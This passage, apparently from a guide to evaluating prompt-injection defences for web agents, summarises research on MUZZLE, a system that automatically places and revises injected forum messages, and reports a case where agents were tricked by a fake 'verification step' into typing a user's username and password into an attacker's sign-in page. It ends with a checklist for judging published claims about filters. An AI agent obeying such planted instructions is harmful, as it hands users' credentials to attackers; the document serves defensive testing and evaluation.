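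These results apply only partly to planted input fields. In the sign-in attacks, the computer-use agent typed something into the attacker's page in 175 of 180 runs without a defence. But the whole page was visible and belonged to the attacker, with no genuine field beside the attacker's. None of the defences tested was a candidate filter. The benchmark shows that a defence's success against a fixed attack is weak evidence of security, but not how much more often attacks would get past a filter if attackers adapted to it.

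### An agent that types its password into a false sign-in page

MUZZLE automates the whole attack, including choosing where on a site to post. It runs the agent on an ordinary task, records what the agent reads, and ranks the places where an outsider could add text. It then writes a message, runs the complete task and, if the attack fails, revises the message or moves it. The attacker can post as a normal user and host a website but can't change the target site's code.

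Syros and colleagues report 44 complete attacks on four web applications. Their tables show that these were 44 of 100 runs, covering several goals, three models and two agent programs. In 71 runs, the agent at least adopted the attacker's goal. None of the agents had a dedicated defence against injection.

MUZZLE compared its adaptive messages with a fixed template from WASP, running each 30 times. The adaptive messages succeeded in 86.7% of runs and the template in 20%. The comparison favours MUZZLE because it covers only goals for which MUZZLE had already found a working attack. Still, a defender who tested only the template would have greatly underestimated the risk.

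The case closest to a planted field was on a forum, where the user had asked the agent to browse posts and reply. The models hesitated when a message told them directly to reveal login details. MUZZLE instead presented signing in as a verification step the task required, and sent the agent to a fake sign-in page. The agent entered the username and password in 4 of 5 runs with GPT-4o, and in 3 of 5 with each of the other two models, GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-VL-32B.

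This attack needed only a forum reply, so people who can't plant a field could use it. It also ended with real credentials in an attacker's input field. That field was on another site, so a rule that allows typing only on approved sites should block the attack, but a filter that looks for duplicates on the forum page would find nothing wrong. A full test of an agent should therefore include both posted messages and planted fields, and report the results separately.

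The nine detectors that Syros and colleagues tried afterwards show again why a filter should also be tested on clean pages. One caught 89.5% of the attacked page states but also flagged 98.2% of the clean ones. None of the other eight caught more than 32.2% of the attacked states.

### Checklist for a published claim

- Did the test use planted input fields, including copies of genuine ones, or only pop-ups and injected text?
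- Who was the attacker? A result for people who post reviews doesn't cover a contaminated library.
- How often did the same attack succeed on the same agent with the filter off?
- How often did the filter remove the planted field, as opposed to the agent ignoring it?
- How often did the filter remove genuine fields, and did the test include honest duplicates such as billing and delivery names?
- Is the rate per field, per step or per form, and did the agent complete the user's task?
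- How many different pages and steps were there, and how high a true rate do those numbers allow?
- Did anyone adapt the attack to the filter, with how many attempts, and did the final rate come from fresh runs?
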